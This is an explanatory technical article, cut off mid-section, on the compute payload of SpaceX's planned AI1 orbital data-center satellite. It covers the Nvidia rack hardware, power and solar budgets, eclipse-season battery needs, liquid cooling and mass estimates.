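# The computing payload of SpaceX's AI1 satellite: Nvidia chips, liquid cooling, radiation and replacement

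## What SpaceX announced and which chips it named

AI1 is a satellite that SpaceX is designing to run AI models on board in low Earth orbit. Solar arrays would power its processors, and radiators would shed their heat into space. According to SpaceX's *Starmind* web page, lasers would carry the results to the company's Starlink internet satellites, which would pass them down to Earth. SpaceX has not yet launched an AI1. It eventually wants to operate up to a million of these satellites, and since mid-2026 it has called the planned constellation Starmind.

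AI1's compute payload consists of its processors, their memory and the internal network that connects them. Most of the processors are GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, but they also suit AI, because running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer, feed data to the GPUs and handle the remaining work. In a data center, these chips sit in racks, which are metal cabinets about the size of a tall refrigerator that also supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections.

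Engineers usually describe the size of such hardware by the electricity it draws, measured in kilowatts. A small electric heater uses roughly one kilowatt, and a 120 kW compute payload uses about as much electricity as a hundred American homes do on average. Power is the most important figure for a satellite because the solar arrays have to supply all of it and the radiators have to shed nearly all of it as heat. It does not measure how many calculations the payload performs, since newer chips do more work per kilowatt. Two quite different computers can therefore have the same power rating, which causes much of the confusion about AI1's chips.

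### The video of 8 June 2026

SpaceX published AI1's specifications on 8 June 2026 in a 30-minute video on X, presented by Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering. The plan for a million satellites was already months old, but Ars Technica noted in *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) that outsiders had known little about the individual satellite.

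| Specification | SpaceX's figure |
|---|---|
| Compute payload, average | 120 kW |
| Compute payload, peak | 150 kW |
| Power per unit of mass | 70 kW per ton |
| Wingspan, deployed | 70 m |
| Height, deployed | 20 m |
| Liquid radiators | up to 110 m² |
| Solar arrays | 150 kW, at 250 W per m² |
| Altitude | about 600 km |

SpaceX repeats the payload, size and mass figures on its Starmind page. The radiator area and altitude come from press accounts of the June announcement, including Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing 747*, and Quartz reported the solar arrays' rating. All these figures are design targets. The announcement came three days before SpaceX was due to price its shares for a stock market listing, at a target valuation of about $1.75 trillion. TechSpot (2026) described the presentation as much a pitch to investors as a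 technical roadmap.

The table doesn't list the satellite's weight, but the figure of 70 kW per ton allows a rough estimate. If SpaceX divided peak power by the mass of the whole vehicle, AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons. If it used average power, AI1 weighs about 1.7 tons. In its *Roadshow Presentation* (2026), the slides it showed investors the same month, SpaceX promised 100 kW per metric ton for an AI satellite whose deployment would begin in 2028. Either the slides describe a later, lighter design, or AI1 falls about 30 percent short of that figure.

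Musk argued that AI1 was feasible because most of the parts already exist. SpaceX has developed solar arrays, thermal systems and laser links for Starlink V3, its next generation of internet satellites, and Dahl called AI1 simpler because it lacks Starlink's large, complicated antennas. The argument is fair for the rest of the spacecraft but weaker for the computing payload, because a Starlink satellite relays internet traffic and has no rack of AI processors to keep cool and working.

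The Decoder, in *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026), expected the payload to suit inference better than training. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, which one machine can often do alone. Training means building the model, which for the largest models takes tens of thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly. The Decoder cited a Google study of orbital computing in which matching a one-gigawatt data center took roughly 10,000 satellites flying only a few hundred meters apart. The links between satellites are what make training at that scale difficult. Inside a single AI1, the GPUs could exchange data over the same kind of short, fast connections that they use on the ground.

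### Whether SpaceX ever chose the GB300

In June Musk also mentioned an Nvidia product, the GB300 rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that work as one machine. In The Star's *Ahead of SpaceX IPO, Musk says AI satellites will use mostly existing technology* (2026), he calls the satellite's 150 kW peak and 120 kW sustained power roughly comparable to a single GB300 rack, which typically draws around 140 kW at its peak. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot also describe the remark as a comparison of power draw, and none of the three accounts reports him saying that AI1 would carry a GB300.

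The GB300 came to mind as a point of comparison because SpaceX was buying very large numbers of them for Colossus II, one of its data centers on the ground. One SpaceX investor slide lists more than 220,000 additional GB300s under terrestrial compute. The slide's separate entry for the AI satellite gives a launch year and a figure for power per ton but doesn't name a chip.

StreamingMeme's *SpaceX details AI1 orbital data centers, supporting Nvidia and Google chips* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of an article in the trade publication Light Reading, comes closest to reporting that AI1 would use the GB300. According to the summary, AI1 would "support" both Nvidia's GB300 and Google's TPUs, the AI processors that Google designs for itself. Support for two competing products is evidence of an open design rather than a decision to use the GB300. On its Starmind page, SpaceX likewise calls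 itself "AI chip vendor agnostic" and promises an architecture that accepts compute modules from any provider.

In June 2026, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, went further and confirmed that the first satellites would use Nvidia components, according to a Quartz report citing Bloomberg. In TechSpot's fuller version, later satellites will rely on radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, the chip factory that SpaceX is developing with Tesla and Intel. Neither outlet quotes Johnsen directly, but everything SpaceX has announced since agrees with the reported remark. Nvidia sells several generations of AI hardware at once, so "Nvidia" could have meant the GB300 or its successor.

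There is good evidence that SpaceX had chosen Nvidia for the first satellites by June, but not that it had chosen the GB300. SpaceX first named a product two months later, and it was from the generation after the GB300.

### From Vera Rubin to Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia had been preparing that generation for orbit before SpaceX was publicly involved. On 16 March 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a space version of its Vera Rubin hardware, which pairs Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs. The six companies it named as already using its computing platforms for space missions included Axiom Space, Planet Labs and Starcloud, but not SpaceX.

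On 4 August 2026 SpaceX announced that it and Nvidia were designing the compute payload together and that each satellite would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, as Arkolith reported in *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*. The announcement called the satellite "Starmind AI1"; coverage of the June video had not used the Starmind name. On a call with investors the same day, Musk described the satellite as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026). This was the first time SpaceX tied the payload to a particular machine. The NVL72 is the full Vera Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Musk added that SpaceX would also install the redesigned computer on the ground, because he expected it to be simpler and cheaper than the standard rack.

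On that call Musk also said that SpaceX was now "exclusive to NVIDIA", because he thought Vera Rubin was the best architecture available. He was explaining which computers SpaceX would buy for its data centers from then on. That is compatible with a satellite design open to every vendor, since a company can build hardware that accepts many chips and still buy from one supplier. The August statements did, however, end any practical doubt about which vendor's chips the first satellites would carry.

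Nvidia gave the hardware its present name, Kyber Galaxy, at its developer conference in Washington on 1 December 2026. It is a Vera Rubin rack that the two companies redesigned for orbit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, it has the same 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as the standard rack at about a third of the size and weight, or roughly half a metric ton. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that it will go into the Starmind satellites and may also go into other companies' spacecraft. Kyber Galaxy is therefore an Nvidia product with SpaceX as its first customer.

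### Launch dates and the FCC's approval

SpaceX's dates have mostly moved earlier. In the documents for its stock market listing, it said it might deploy AI satellites "as early as 2028". In June, Quartz cited a Reuters report, based on two people who had attended investor presentations, that SpaceX was aiming for first demonstrations in late 2027. These flights would show that the technology works but would not yet earn money. In August, Musk told investors that launches would begin in 2027. Later that month, Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026), also citing Musk, narrowed this to the fourth quarter, with a larger deployment in 2028. Techstrong.it described the same plan as prototype testing in 2027 and mass production in 2028. The dates are consistent if the 2027 launches are prototypes and the first real deployment comes in 2028.

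Mass production depends on Gigasat, a factory that SpaceX is building in Bastrop, Texas, where it already makes Starlink's user terminals. SpaceX says the site could eventually hold more than 11 million square feet of manufacturing space. In the June video, Musk said he expected the factory to be working at "some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027, a vague target quoted in *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* (Howell, 2026). SpaceX's Starmind page is more ambitious, describing the production and deployment of thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". The satellites would also need Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026. A delay to either the factory or the rocket would hold back the constellation even if the payload were ready.

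SpaceX has most of the regulatory approval it asked for. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that assigns radio frequencies to commercial satellites, approved the constellation on 25 November 2026. The approval is conditional and covers part of the application, and the FCC deferred its decision on the rest (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA and SpaceX Plan Vera Rubin Platform for Starmind Satellites*, 2026). SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). It may use six combinations of altitude and inclination, the angle between an orbit and the equator.

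The first deadline is lenient, since it falls about six years after SpaceX's own target date. The second will be harder to meet because it requires 100,000 satellites, a tenth of the million, and SpaceX was operating about 10,200 Starlink satellites of all kinds at the end of June 2026.

Two other satellite operators, Amazon's Kuiper Systems and Viasat, opposed the application, as did the American Astronomical Society. Their objections concerned orbital debris, collisions and harm to astronomy. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. Its approval does not establish that the computing hardware will work, which SpaceX and Nvidia still have to show.

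SpaceX may want more than a million satellites. In a May filing quoted by Techstrong.it, the company said its long-term goal was to launch 100 gigawatts of computing into space every year. At 120 kW per satellite, that is about 830,000 satellites a year. SpaceX would reach a million in about fourteen months at that rate, unless later models carry far more computing power than AI1.

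## What is inside a GB300 rack

The GB300 rack's full name is GB300 NVL72. It is a cabinet about 60 cm wide, a little over a meter deep and taller than most people. Nvidia designs it, and server makers such as Lenovo, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) build and sell it.

| Property | GB300 rack |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 Blackwell Ultra |
| CPUs | 36 Grace |
| GPU memory | 20 TB |
| CPU memory | 17 TB |
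| Combined speed of links between GPUs | 130 TB per second |
| Peak computing rate, 4-bit numbers | 1,080 petaFLOPS |
| Mass, with coolant | about 1,500 kg |
| Rated power | 132 to 140 kW |
| Short peaks | 150 to 155 kW |

The chip, memory and computing figures come from Nvidia's product page, and the mass comes from HPE. HPE rates the rack at 132 kW, Lenovo at 135 kW and Supermicro (2026) at 132 to 140 kW. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Yang, 2025), a set of slides by an Nvidia systems architect, budgets 1.1 megawatts of continuous power and 1.2 megawatts of peak power for eight racks, or 137.5 and 150 kW per rack. The 140 kW mentioned alongside Musk's comparison is therefore close to the rack's steady draw under full load, and brief peaks go higher.

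### How 72 GPUs act as one

The processors sit in 18 compute trays, flat metal drawers that each hold four GPUs and two CPUs. Every GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory mounted beside the processor, which can read it at 8 TB per second. Nine more trays hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs.

Engineers treat the whole cabinet as a single computer because of NVLink. Each GPU has 18 links, according to Nvidia. The nine switch trays contain 18 switch chips with 72 ports each, according to Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the previous rack, the GB200, which has the same layout. That is one link per GPU for each switch chip and one port per chip for each GPU, so every GPU can connect directly to every switch chip, and data can travel from any GPU to any other through just one switch.

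Each GPU's links carry a combined 1.8 TB per second, counting both directions, which is nine times the speed of the GPU's network connection to other racks. A program can therefore spread one large model across all 72 GPUs without leaving them idle for long while data moves between them. The links run through passive copper cables, which carry signals this fast for only a couple of meters, so the GPUs have to sit close together.

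One petaFLOPS is a million billion additions or multiplications per second. The rack reaches its peak of 1,080 petaFLOPS only with 4-bit numbers, which can each take just 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, compensates for this by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor. Nvidia says the result is often within about 1 percent of the accuracy of 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, each GPU reaches 5 petaFLOPS instead of 15, for a rack total of 360.

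Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit rate of 1,440 petaFLOPS. This "sparse" figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and it applies only if developers have set some of the model's numbers to zero in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's "without sparsity" figures can also be misleading. It lists 720 petaFLOPS at 8 bits for the DGX-branded version of the rack, twice the total calculated from its figures for the individual chip. Figures for a GB300 and a later payload are comparable only if they use the same number format and the same assumption about zeros.

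### From the building's supply to the chips

The rack takes alternating current from the building at a few hundred volts. Six or eight power shelves, each with six power supplies, convert it to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into a busbar, a thick metal bar that runs down the back of the cabinet. The trays clip onto this bar. Circuits inside each tray then lower the voltage to the roughly one volt that the processors use.

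At 50 volts, 135 kW is 2,700 amperes, nearly twice the busbar's rating of 1,400. The busbar can handle this because the rack has power shelves at both the top and the bottom, so each end of the bar carries only about half the current. Eight shelves can together deliver 264 kW, which lets the rack keep running if half of them fail.

Capacitors take up about half the volume of each power supply, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. GPUs that train a model together speed up and pause together, so their power draw jumps up and down. To even this out, the capacitors charge during the pauses and discharge during the bursts. When Nvidia tested the new supplies while training a language model, peak demand on the grid fell by 30 percent. The capacitors store 65 joules per GPU, enough to run the whole rack for about 35 milliseconds, so they can smooth short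 swings in power but can't cover an outage.

Most of the rack's heat comes from the GPUs. Nvidia allows each one up to 1,400 watts, or 101 kW for all 72, which is about three quarters of the rack's rated power. Lenovo lists a lower maximum of 1,100 watts, at which the GPUs would still produce well over half the heat. The CPUs and their memory add about 11 kW. The rest comes from the switches, network adapters, storage drives and fans, and from losses in the power supplies.

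### Why the rack needs liquid cooling

A compute tray is less than 4.5 cm tall and can give off about 6 kW of heat. Air can cool the same generation of GPU, but only with far more space around it. Yang's slides include an air-cooled machine with eight GPUs that is ten times as tall as a compute tray. A cabinet holds four of these machines, or 32 GPUs. Water makes tighter packing possible because it carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature.

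The liquid flows through channels inside cold plates, which are metal plates pressed against the GPUs, CPUs, switch chips and main network adapters. Operators can use deionized water or a water-glycol mixture. Lenovo's guide, which follows Nvidia's reference design, allows the coolant to enter the rack at up to 45°C and sets a required flow rate for each inlet temperature. The last column below is calculated assuming that the water absorbs 118 kW of heat, the figure in Lenovo's interactive model of the rack.

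| Coolant entering | Required flow | Pressure drop | Coolant leaving (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 59 liters/min | 2.3 psi | 54°C |
| 30°C | 71 liters/min | 3.2 psi | 54°C |
| 35°C | 89 liters/min | 4.9 psi | 54°C |
| 40°C | 119 liters/min | 8.5 psi | 54°C |
| 45°C | 177 liters/min | 18.4 psi | 55°C |

The coolant leaves at almost the same temperature in every row, so the engineers seem to have set the flow to keep the outlet at about 54°C. Coolant that enters warmer can absorb less heat before it reaches that temperature, so the pumps have to move more of it. Raising the inlet temperature from 25°C to 45°C triples the flow and multiplies the pressure drop by eight. Yang's figure for 40°C, about 1,000 liters a minute for eight racks, is within about 5 percent of Lenovo's.

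On the ground, warm coolant saves money because outdoor air can cool it for most of the year without refrigeration. In orbit, warm coolant helps because a hotter radiator sheds more heat from the same area.

Air cools part of the rack, although Nvidia's product page calls it "fully liquid-cooled". Yang puts the share of heat that goes into the air at 13 percent, and Lenovo's model of the rack puts the amount at 18 kW. The air-cooled parts include the storage drives, the plug-in modules for network cables, the boards that distribute power within each tray, and the power supplies. Each compute tray has eight fans, which makes 144 in the rack.

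### What the rack takes for granted

A GB300 rack relies on the building around it to remove its heat. In HPE's version, a separate pumping unit circulates the coolant and transfers its heat to the building's water loop, and equipment outside releases it into the atmosphere. Supermicro offers a unit that needs no building water and blows the heat into the room's air instead. A satellite in orbit has neither a building water loop nor surrounding air, so it has to carry radiators.

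The fans also can't cool anything without air. Engineers would have to connect the air-cooled parts to the liquid circuit or seal them in a gas-filled container. Even thin air limits the standard rack. Lenovo supports it only up to 1,524 meters above sea level and lowers the maximum permitted air temperature as altitude increases.

The ground rack also depends on gravity. It has a pan to catch leaking coolant and a valve at the top of its pipework to let out trapped air, and neither would work in orbit. Gravity at 600 km is still more than 80 percent as strong as on the ground, but a satellite and everything inside it fall together, so liquids don't settle and bubbles don't rise.

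AI1 also has no grid to draw on, so its own electrical system must absorb the sudden power swings that power stations handle on Earth. High power also brings a risk of arcing. Brian Sierawski, an engineer at Vanderbilt University, warns in *Why Modern AI Racks Would Struggle in Orbit Today* (Sahota, 2026) that the electrically charged gas around a satellite can cause arcs, which can destroy power components.

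Data centers also rely on technicians. Lenovo advises customers to keep spare trays on site, equal to at least 2 percent of the number installed, so that technicians can replace a failed tray by the next business day. Replacing the tray is often the only practical repair. The CPU, for instance, is soldered in place, so replacing it means replacing the whole module. No technician will be able to visit an AI1, so its software has to detect faults, restart hardware and work around whatever stays broken.

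Mass is the clearest reason SpaceX couldn't simply launch a standard GB300 rack. The rack weighs 1,500 kg, which in a data center only requires a strong enough floor. If the whole AI1 satellite weighs the estimated 1.7 to 2.1 tons, the rack would leave only 200 to 600 kg for the solar arrays, radiators, engines and everything else.

The computing hardware, in the compute and switch trays, weighs about 675 kg by Lenovo's figures, less than half of HPE's total. The empty cabinet weighs 185 kg, and most of the rest is power shelves, cables, pipes and coolant. A satellite doesn't need all of this. For example, its solar arrays produce direct current, so the payload doesn't need power supplies that convert alternating current. The rack could be made much lighter without removing any processors, and Nvidia and SpaceX say they have done this with its successor.

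### Running a model and training one

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists room for larger models and longer inputs among the GB300's main advantages over the GB200. It puts the usable memory at 278 GB per GPU, or about 20 TB for the rack. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, an AI model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) takes up a little over half a terabyte, so the rack's GPU memory could hold more than 30 models of that size. In practice an operator would load fewer, because the GPUs also need memory for the conversations in progress, and long conversations with many users can take up a lot of it.

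A rack running models exchanges only questions and answers with the outside, which is very little data when they are text. A second satellite could therefore serve more users without connecting to the first.

Training a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, takes far more than one rack. Yang describes clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks. SpaceX has listed 220,000 GB300s for its own ground data centers, which would fill about 3,000 racks if that figure counts individual GPUs. A training run that kept 100,000 GPUs busy for three months would take a single rack about 350 years.

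More racks help only if they can exchange data quickly, because the GPUs repeatedly combine their results and a slow connection delays all of them. Each GPU in a GB300 rack therefore has its own 800-gigabit-per-second link to the rest of the cluster, for a total of 57.6 terabits per second per rack. In Yang's layout, every eight GB300 racks come with ten more cabinets for network switches, storage and management. Laser links between AI1 satellites would have to replace that network.

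Some training fits in one rack. HPE sells the GB300 for fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with additional data), and a single rack can also train smaller models from scratch. An AI1 with similar hardware could do both without help from another satellite.

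## What the 120 kW and 150 kW ratings mean

SpaceX's ratings of 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak refer to the electricity AI1's compute payload draws. The solar arrays have to produce more than that because power converters lose some as heat, the spacecraft's own equipment uses some, and batteries need charging for when Earth blocks the Sun. SpaceX has published figures for the arrays and the payload but almost nothing about these other uses and losses. Musk raised both ratings in July 2026, but the June figures are still the best place to start because they are the most complete.

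### From sunlight to the chips

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun. Quartz reported in June that the arrays would generate 150 kW at 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of 600 m², a little more than two tennis courts. About 817 kW of sunlight falls on that area, so the arrays would convert 18 percent of it into electricity. Good rooftop silicon panels convert a little over 20 percent, and the expensive multi-layer cells on many satellites convert about 30 percent. An efficiency of 18 percent therefore suggests silicon cells, with some allowance for heat and for gaps between the cells.

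The table shows where the power goes from there. The 5 percent for conversion losses and the 5 kW for the spacecraft's own systems are assumptions, because SpaceX hasn't disclosed either figure.

| Stage, in full sunlight | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on 600 m² of array | 817 kW | Calculated |
| Array output | 150 kW | SpaceX |
| After a 5 percent conversion loss | 142.5 kW | Assumed loss |
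| After 5 kW for spacecraft systems | 137.5 kW | Assumed load |
| Average payload draw | 120 kW | SpaceX |
| Left for charging batteries | 17.5 kW | Calculated |

Thrusters are probably the largest of those other loads while they are firing. SpaceX rated the electric thruster on its Starlink V2 Mini satellites at 4.2 kW in 2023, and AI1 is a bigger satellite. The pumps need less power. Lenovo's flow and pressure figures for the GB300 rack imply that pushing coolant through it takes under 0.4 kW even at the highest flow, although the radiators and pump losses would add to that. SpaceX says its satellites will cut the power overhead of cooling by "an order of magnitude" compared with data centers on the ground, which is believable for a system with pumps but no chillers or cooling towers. Lasers, flight computers and heaters also use power.

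An average load of 120 kW fits this budget in full sunlight, but a peak load of 150 kW would take the arrays' entire output and leave nothing for the pumps, lasers and thrusters. Under the same assumptions, the payload would be about 12.5 kW short at peak. Batteries could cover the shortfall, and the satellite could also avoid firing its thrusters during a burst. SpaceX didn't say in June which it intended.

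### Average, sustained and guaranteed

SpaceX calls the 120 kW figure an "average", while TechSpot and other outlets called it "sustained". A sustained rating means the payload can draw 120 kW at any hour for as long as its operator likes. With an average rating, the draw may vary, for example from 150 kW in one hour to 90 kW in the next, and the payload may have to slow down at certain times of the year.

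On 16 July 2026, Musk wrote on X that GPUs running models around the clock use about two-thirds of their peak power on average, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), an article on the blog of a Tesla accessories shop. The average rating may therefore describe the power the chips draw in normal use. GPUs draw less while they wait for requests or for data from memory, so a payload's average can be much lower than its peak without anyone restricting it.

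That explanation covers demand, not how much power the satellite can supply. SpaceX hasn't said whether the average is taken over an orbit, a day or a year, or whether it includes time in Earth's shadow. In AI1's orbit, the choice of period makes a large difference to the average.

### Eclipse seasons and batteries

AI1 would fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path whose plane turns once a year to keep a nearly constant angle to the Sun. If the path follows the line between day and night, the satellite spends most of the year in unbroken sunlight. On its web page, SpaceX calls the solar power "continuous".

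At about 600 km it wouldn't be. A sun-synchronous orbit at that height misses the poles by about 8 degrees, and Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees. Around one solstice the two angles add up to about 31 degrees, and part of the orbit swings behind Earth. The geometry gives these results:

- The eclipse season lasts about three months a year.
- The longest eclipses take about 21 minutes out of each 97-minute orbit.
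- Over a full year the satellite is in sunlight about 96 percent of the time.

Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reports that the satellites will be in sunlight 98 percent of the time. That would fit an orbit at about 900 km. Above roughly 1,400 km, a satellite in this kind of orbit never enters Earth's shadow. Noqta's *SpaceX and NVIDIA Partner to Build an AI Supercomputer in Orbit* (2026) gives an altitude range of 500 to 2,000 km for the constellation, so the time in sunlight could differ between groups of satellites.

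In the darkest weeks, around the solstice, an array that produces 150 kW in sunlight averages only 118 kW over a whole orbit, which is less than the payload's average rating of 120 kW even before losses. With the assumptions in the table and a 10 percent loss in the batteries, the payload could average about 105 kW in those orbits. AI1 as SpaceX described it in June therefore couldn't have supplied 120 kW continuously all year. It could plausibly have averaged 120 kW over a year, because its arrays would have averaged about 143 kW over that period.

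SpaceX can choose when the eclipse season falls. Satellites that cross the equator northward at dusk have eclipses around June, and those that cross northward at dawn have them around December. December is slightly better because sunlight is about 7 percent stronger in early January, when Earth is closest to the Sun, than in early July.

Keeping the payload at 120 kW through a 21-minute eclipse, with 5 kW for the rest of the spacecraft, takes about 43 kWh, less than many electric cars carry. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a lithium-ion pack, the batteries would weigh about 215 kg if each eclipse drained them completely. But deep discharge wears batteries out, and AI1 would go through about 1,400 eclipses a year. Using only half the capacity each time would double the weight to about 430 kg, nearly as much as the Kyber Galaxy computer.

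Batteries of that size could cover the 12.5 kW shortfall at peak for more than three hours, so eclipses determine how much battery capacity AI1 needs. A smaller battery would be enough if the payload slowed down or paused in the dark. Halving the payload's draw would roughly halve the capacity needed, and moving requests to satellites in sunlight could hide the interruption from users. SpaceX hasn't disclosed AI1's battery capacity or what the payload will do during an eclipse.

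The arrays will also produce less power as they age, because radiation and repeated heating and cooling damage solar cells. SpaceX hasn't published a rate of loss, or said whether 150 kW describes new arrays or arrays at the end of their life. If new arrays produce 150 kW and lose 1 percent a year, they would produce 143 kW after five years. At 3 percent a year, they would produce 129 kW, leaving about 117 kW for the payload even in full sunlight.

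### Running a 140 kW rack on 120 kW

The GB300 rack that Musk used as a comparison draws about 140 kW under full load, so it would have to use 20 kW less to stay within AI1's June average of 120 kW. An operator could slow all the chips a little, switch some of them off, or run everything at full power for only part of the time.

Slowing the chips cuts power with the least loss of computing. An operator sets a power cap in software, and each GPU lowers its clock speed and voltage to stay under it. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage. A slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. If voltage fell in proportion to speed, power would vary with the cube of the speed, and a 20 percent cut in power would slow the chip by only 7 percent. Real chips slow somewhat more, because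 some of their power doesn't depend on speed and their voltage can't fall below a minimum.

Bringing the rack down to 120 kW means limiting each GPU to about 1,120 watts instead of 1,400, a fifth less. Most of the cut would have to come from the GPUs because the switches and other parts need nearly the same power at any speed.

*From Words to Watts* (Samsi et al., 2023) measured the effect of such a cap on Nvidia's A100, a GPU two generations older than Blackwell, running Meta's language model LLaMA 65B. Lowering the cap from 250 to 175 watts, a 30 percent cut, slowed the model by about 7 percent and reduced its energy use by about 23 percent. At 150 watts the slowdown grew to about 19 percent, so the penalty rises steeply at low caps.

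Nvidia's *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025) covers newer hardware, the B200, which is in the same Blackwell family as the GB300's chips. Its power-saving settings cut energy use by up to 15 percent while important applications kept more than 97 percent of their performance. The settings adjust more than a simple power cap does, and Nvidia has an interest in good results. Still, both sets of measurements suggest that a GB300 rack held to 120 kW would lose between a few percent and 10 percent of its speed. The loss would be smallest when the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for memory, as they often do when a model writes an answer one word at a time. Training and reading long documents keep the processors busier and would probably slow down more.

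Switching off chips is a worse option. A compute tray uses about 6 kW, so saving 20 kW means turning off four of the 18 trays, which removes 22 percent of the GPUs and 4.6 TB of their memory. Running fewer trays makes more sense when some have already failed.

Running at full power only part of the time loses about as much output. If the rack drew 40 kW while idle, it could run at 140 kW for 80 percent of the time and idle for the rest, losing a fifth of its output. It would lose nothing if it idled only when it had no work. By Musk's two-thirds rule, a rack that peaks at 150 kW would average 100 kW when running models for users, so it could run on 120 kW without a cap as long as batteries covered the peaks.

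### The higher ratings since July

In the same July post, Musk raised the payload's peak power to about 250 kW and its average to about 160 kW. He described the new peak as battery-assisted, which confirms that batteries will help with bursts. BASENOR reports that the increase lets AI1 carry a Vera Rubin rack, which needs more power than a GB300.

The figures continued to change. In August, Channel Insider gave an average of 175 kW and a wingspan of 75 meters instead of 70, and Engadget reported a 210 kW array. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by October Musk was promising arrays of more than 250 kW, about 20 percent more than the International Space Station generates. SpaceX's Starmind page, which opened in July, lists the original payload figures.

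| 2026 | Payload, average | Payload, peak | Solar arrays | Array area at 250 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 120 kW | 150 kW | 150 kW | 600 m² |
| July | about 160 kW | about 250 kW | not given | – |
| August | 175 kW | 250 kW | 210 kW | 840 m² |
| October | 160 to 210 kW | about 250 kW | over 250 kW | over 1,000 m² |

The larger arrays make eclipses much less of a problem than they were for the June design. With the same assumed losses, a payload that averages 175 kW through the darkest orbits needs an array of about 247 kW. Only the October figure is large enough, and just barely. SpaceX hasn't said it sized the arrays this way, and it may just have wanted them to match the payload's new peak.

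The source of the extra power is less clear. The wingspan grew by only 7 percent, while the arrays' rating grew by at least two-thirds. If the panels are as wide as before, the cells would have to produce nearly 390 watts per square meter. That means converting 29 percent of the sunlight into electricity, an efficiency associated with expensive multi-layer cells. If the cells are the same, the panels have to be more than 50 percent wider. Either change adds expense or mass. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counts solar arrays among the major items whose cost must fall considerably before data centers in space make sense.

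### How much the whole satellite weighs

AI1's estimated mass is 1.7 tons if SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton refers to average power, and 2.1 tons if it refers to peak power. SpaceX's page labels the figure "vehicle efficiency", so the mass presumably covers the whole vehicle, including the payload, solar arrays, batteries, radiators with their coolant, lasers, thrusters, shielding and structure. SpaceX doesn't say whether it includes propellant, or whether a "ton" means 1,000 kg or the American short ton of 907 kg. Using the short ton would lower both estimates by 9 percent.

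The two estimates differ by a little over 400 kg, about the weight of the larger battery pack. After subtracting half a ton for Kyber Galaxy, the lower estimate leaves 1.2 tons for everything else and the higher one leaves 1.6. If the 600 m² of solar arrays weighed 2 kg per square meter with their supports, they would use up all of the 1.2 tons. At 1 kg per square meter they would take half of it, leaving about 600 kg for the batteries, radiators and thrusters.

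Musk's new ratings widen the range of possible weights. If AI1 still achieves 70 kW per ton, a 250 kW peak implies 3.6 tons and a 175 kW average implies 2.5 tons. If the satellite still weighs 2.1 tons, it reaches 117 kW per ton at peak, more than the 100 kW per metric ton that SpaceX promised investors. In that case, SpaceX would have had to add at least 60 kW of solar arrays without increasing the total weight, which is hard to believe unless it saved a lot of weight elsewhere.

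Launch plans offer a rough check on the satellite's weight. BASENOR and Jin report that each Starship would carry 30 to 50 of the satellites. SpaceX is designing the rocket to lift about 100 metric tons to low orbit, so each satellite could weigh between 2 and 3.3 tons. At 2.1 tons per satellite, a Starship could lift 47, and a constellation of a million would take about 21,000 launches. At 3.6 tons, it could lift only 27, and the constellation would take about 37,000 launches.

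## How liquid carries heat from the chips to the radiators

AI1's chips would release their heat inside a compact box, while the radiators that shed it would extend several meters away. Solid metal can't practically carry 120 kW that far, because an aluminum bar 5 m long, with one end 20°C hotter than the other, would need a cross-section of 150 m². SpaceX therefore plans to pump a liquid between the chips and the radiators.

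### From cold plate to radiator and back

The circuit starts at the cold plates. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes a blade (a slim computing drawer) from Nvidia's ground-based Kyber rack that has a cold plate for each of its four Rubin GPUs and two more for its Vera CPUs. Copper heat pipes cool the storage drives and network modules, which are air-cooled in a GB300 rack. Fast Company Middle East reports that the trays of the Vera Rubin rack have no fans. So Nvidia had already worked out how to cool these parts without air before it adapted the hardware for orbit.

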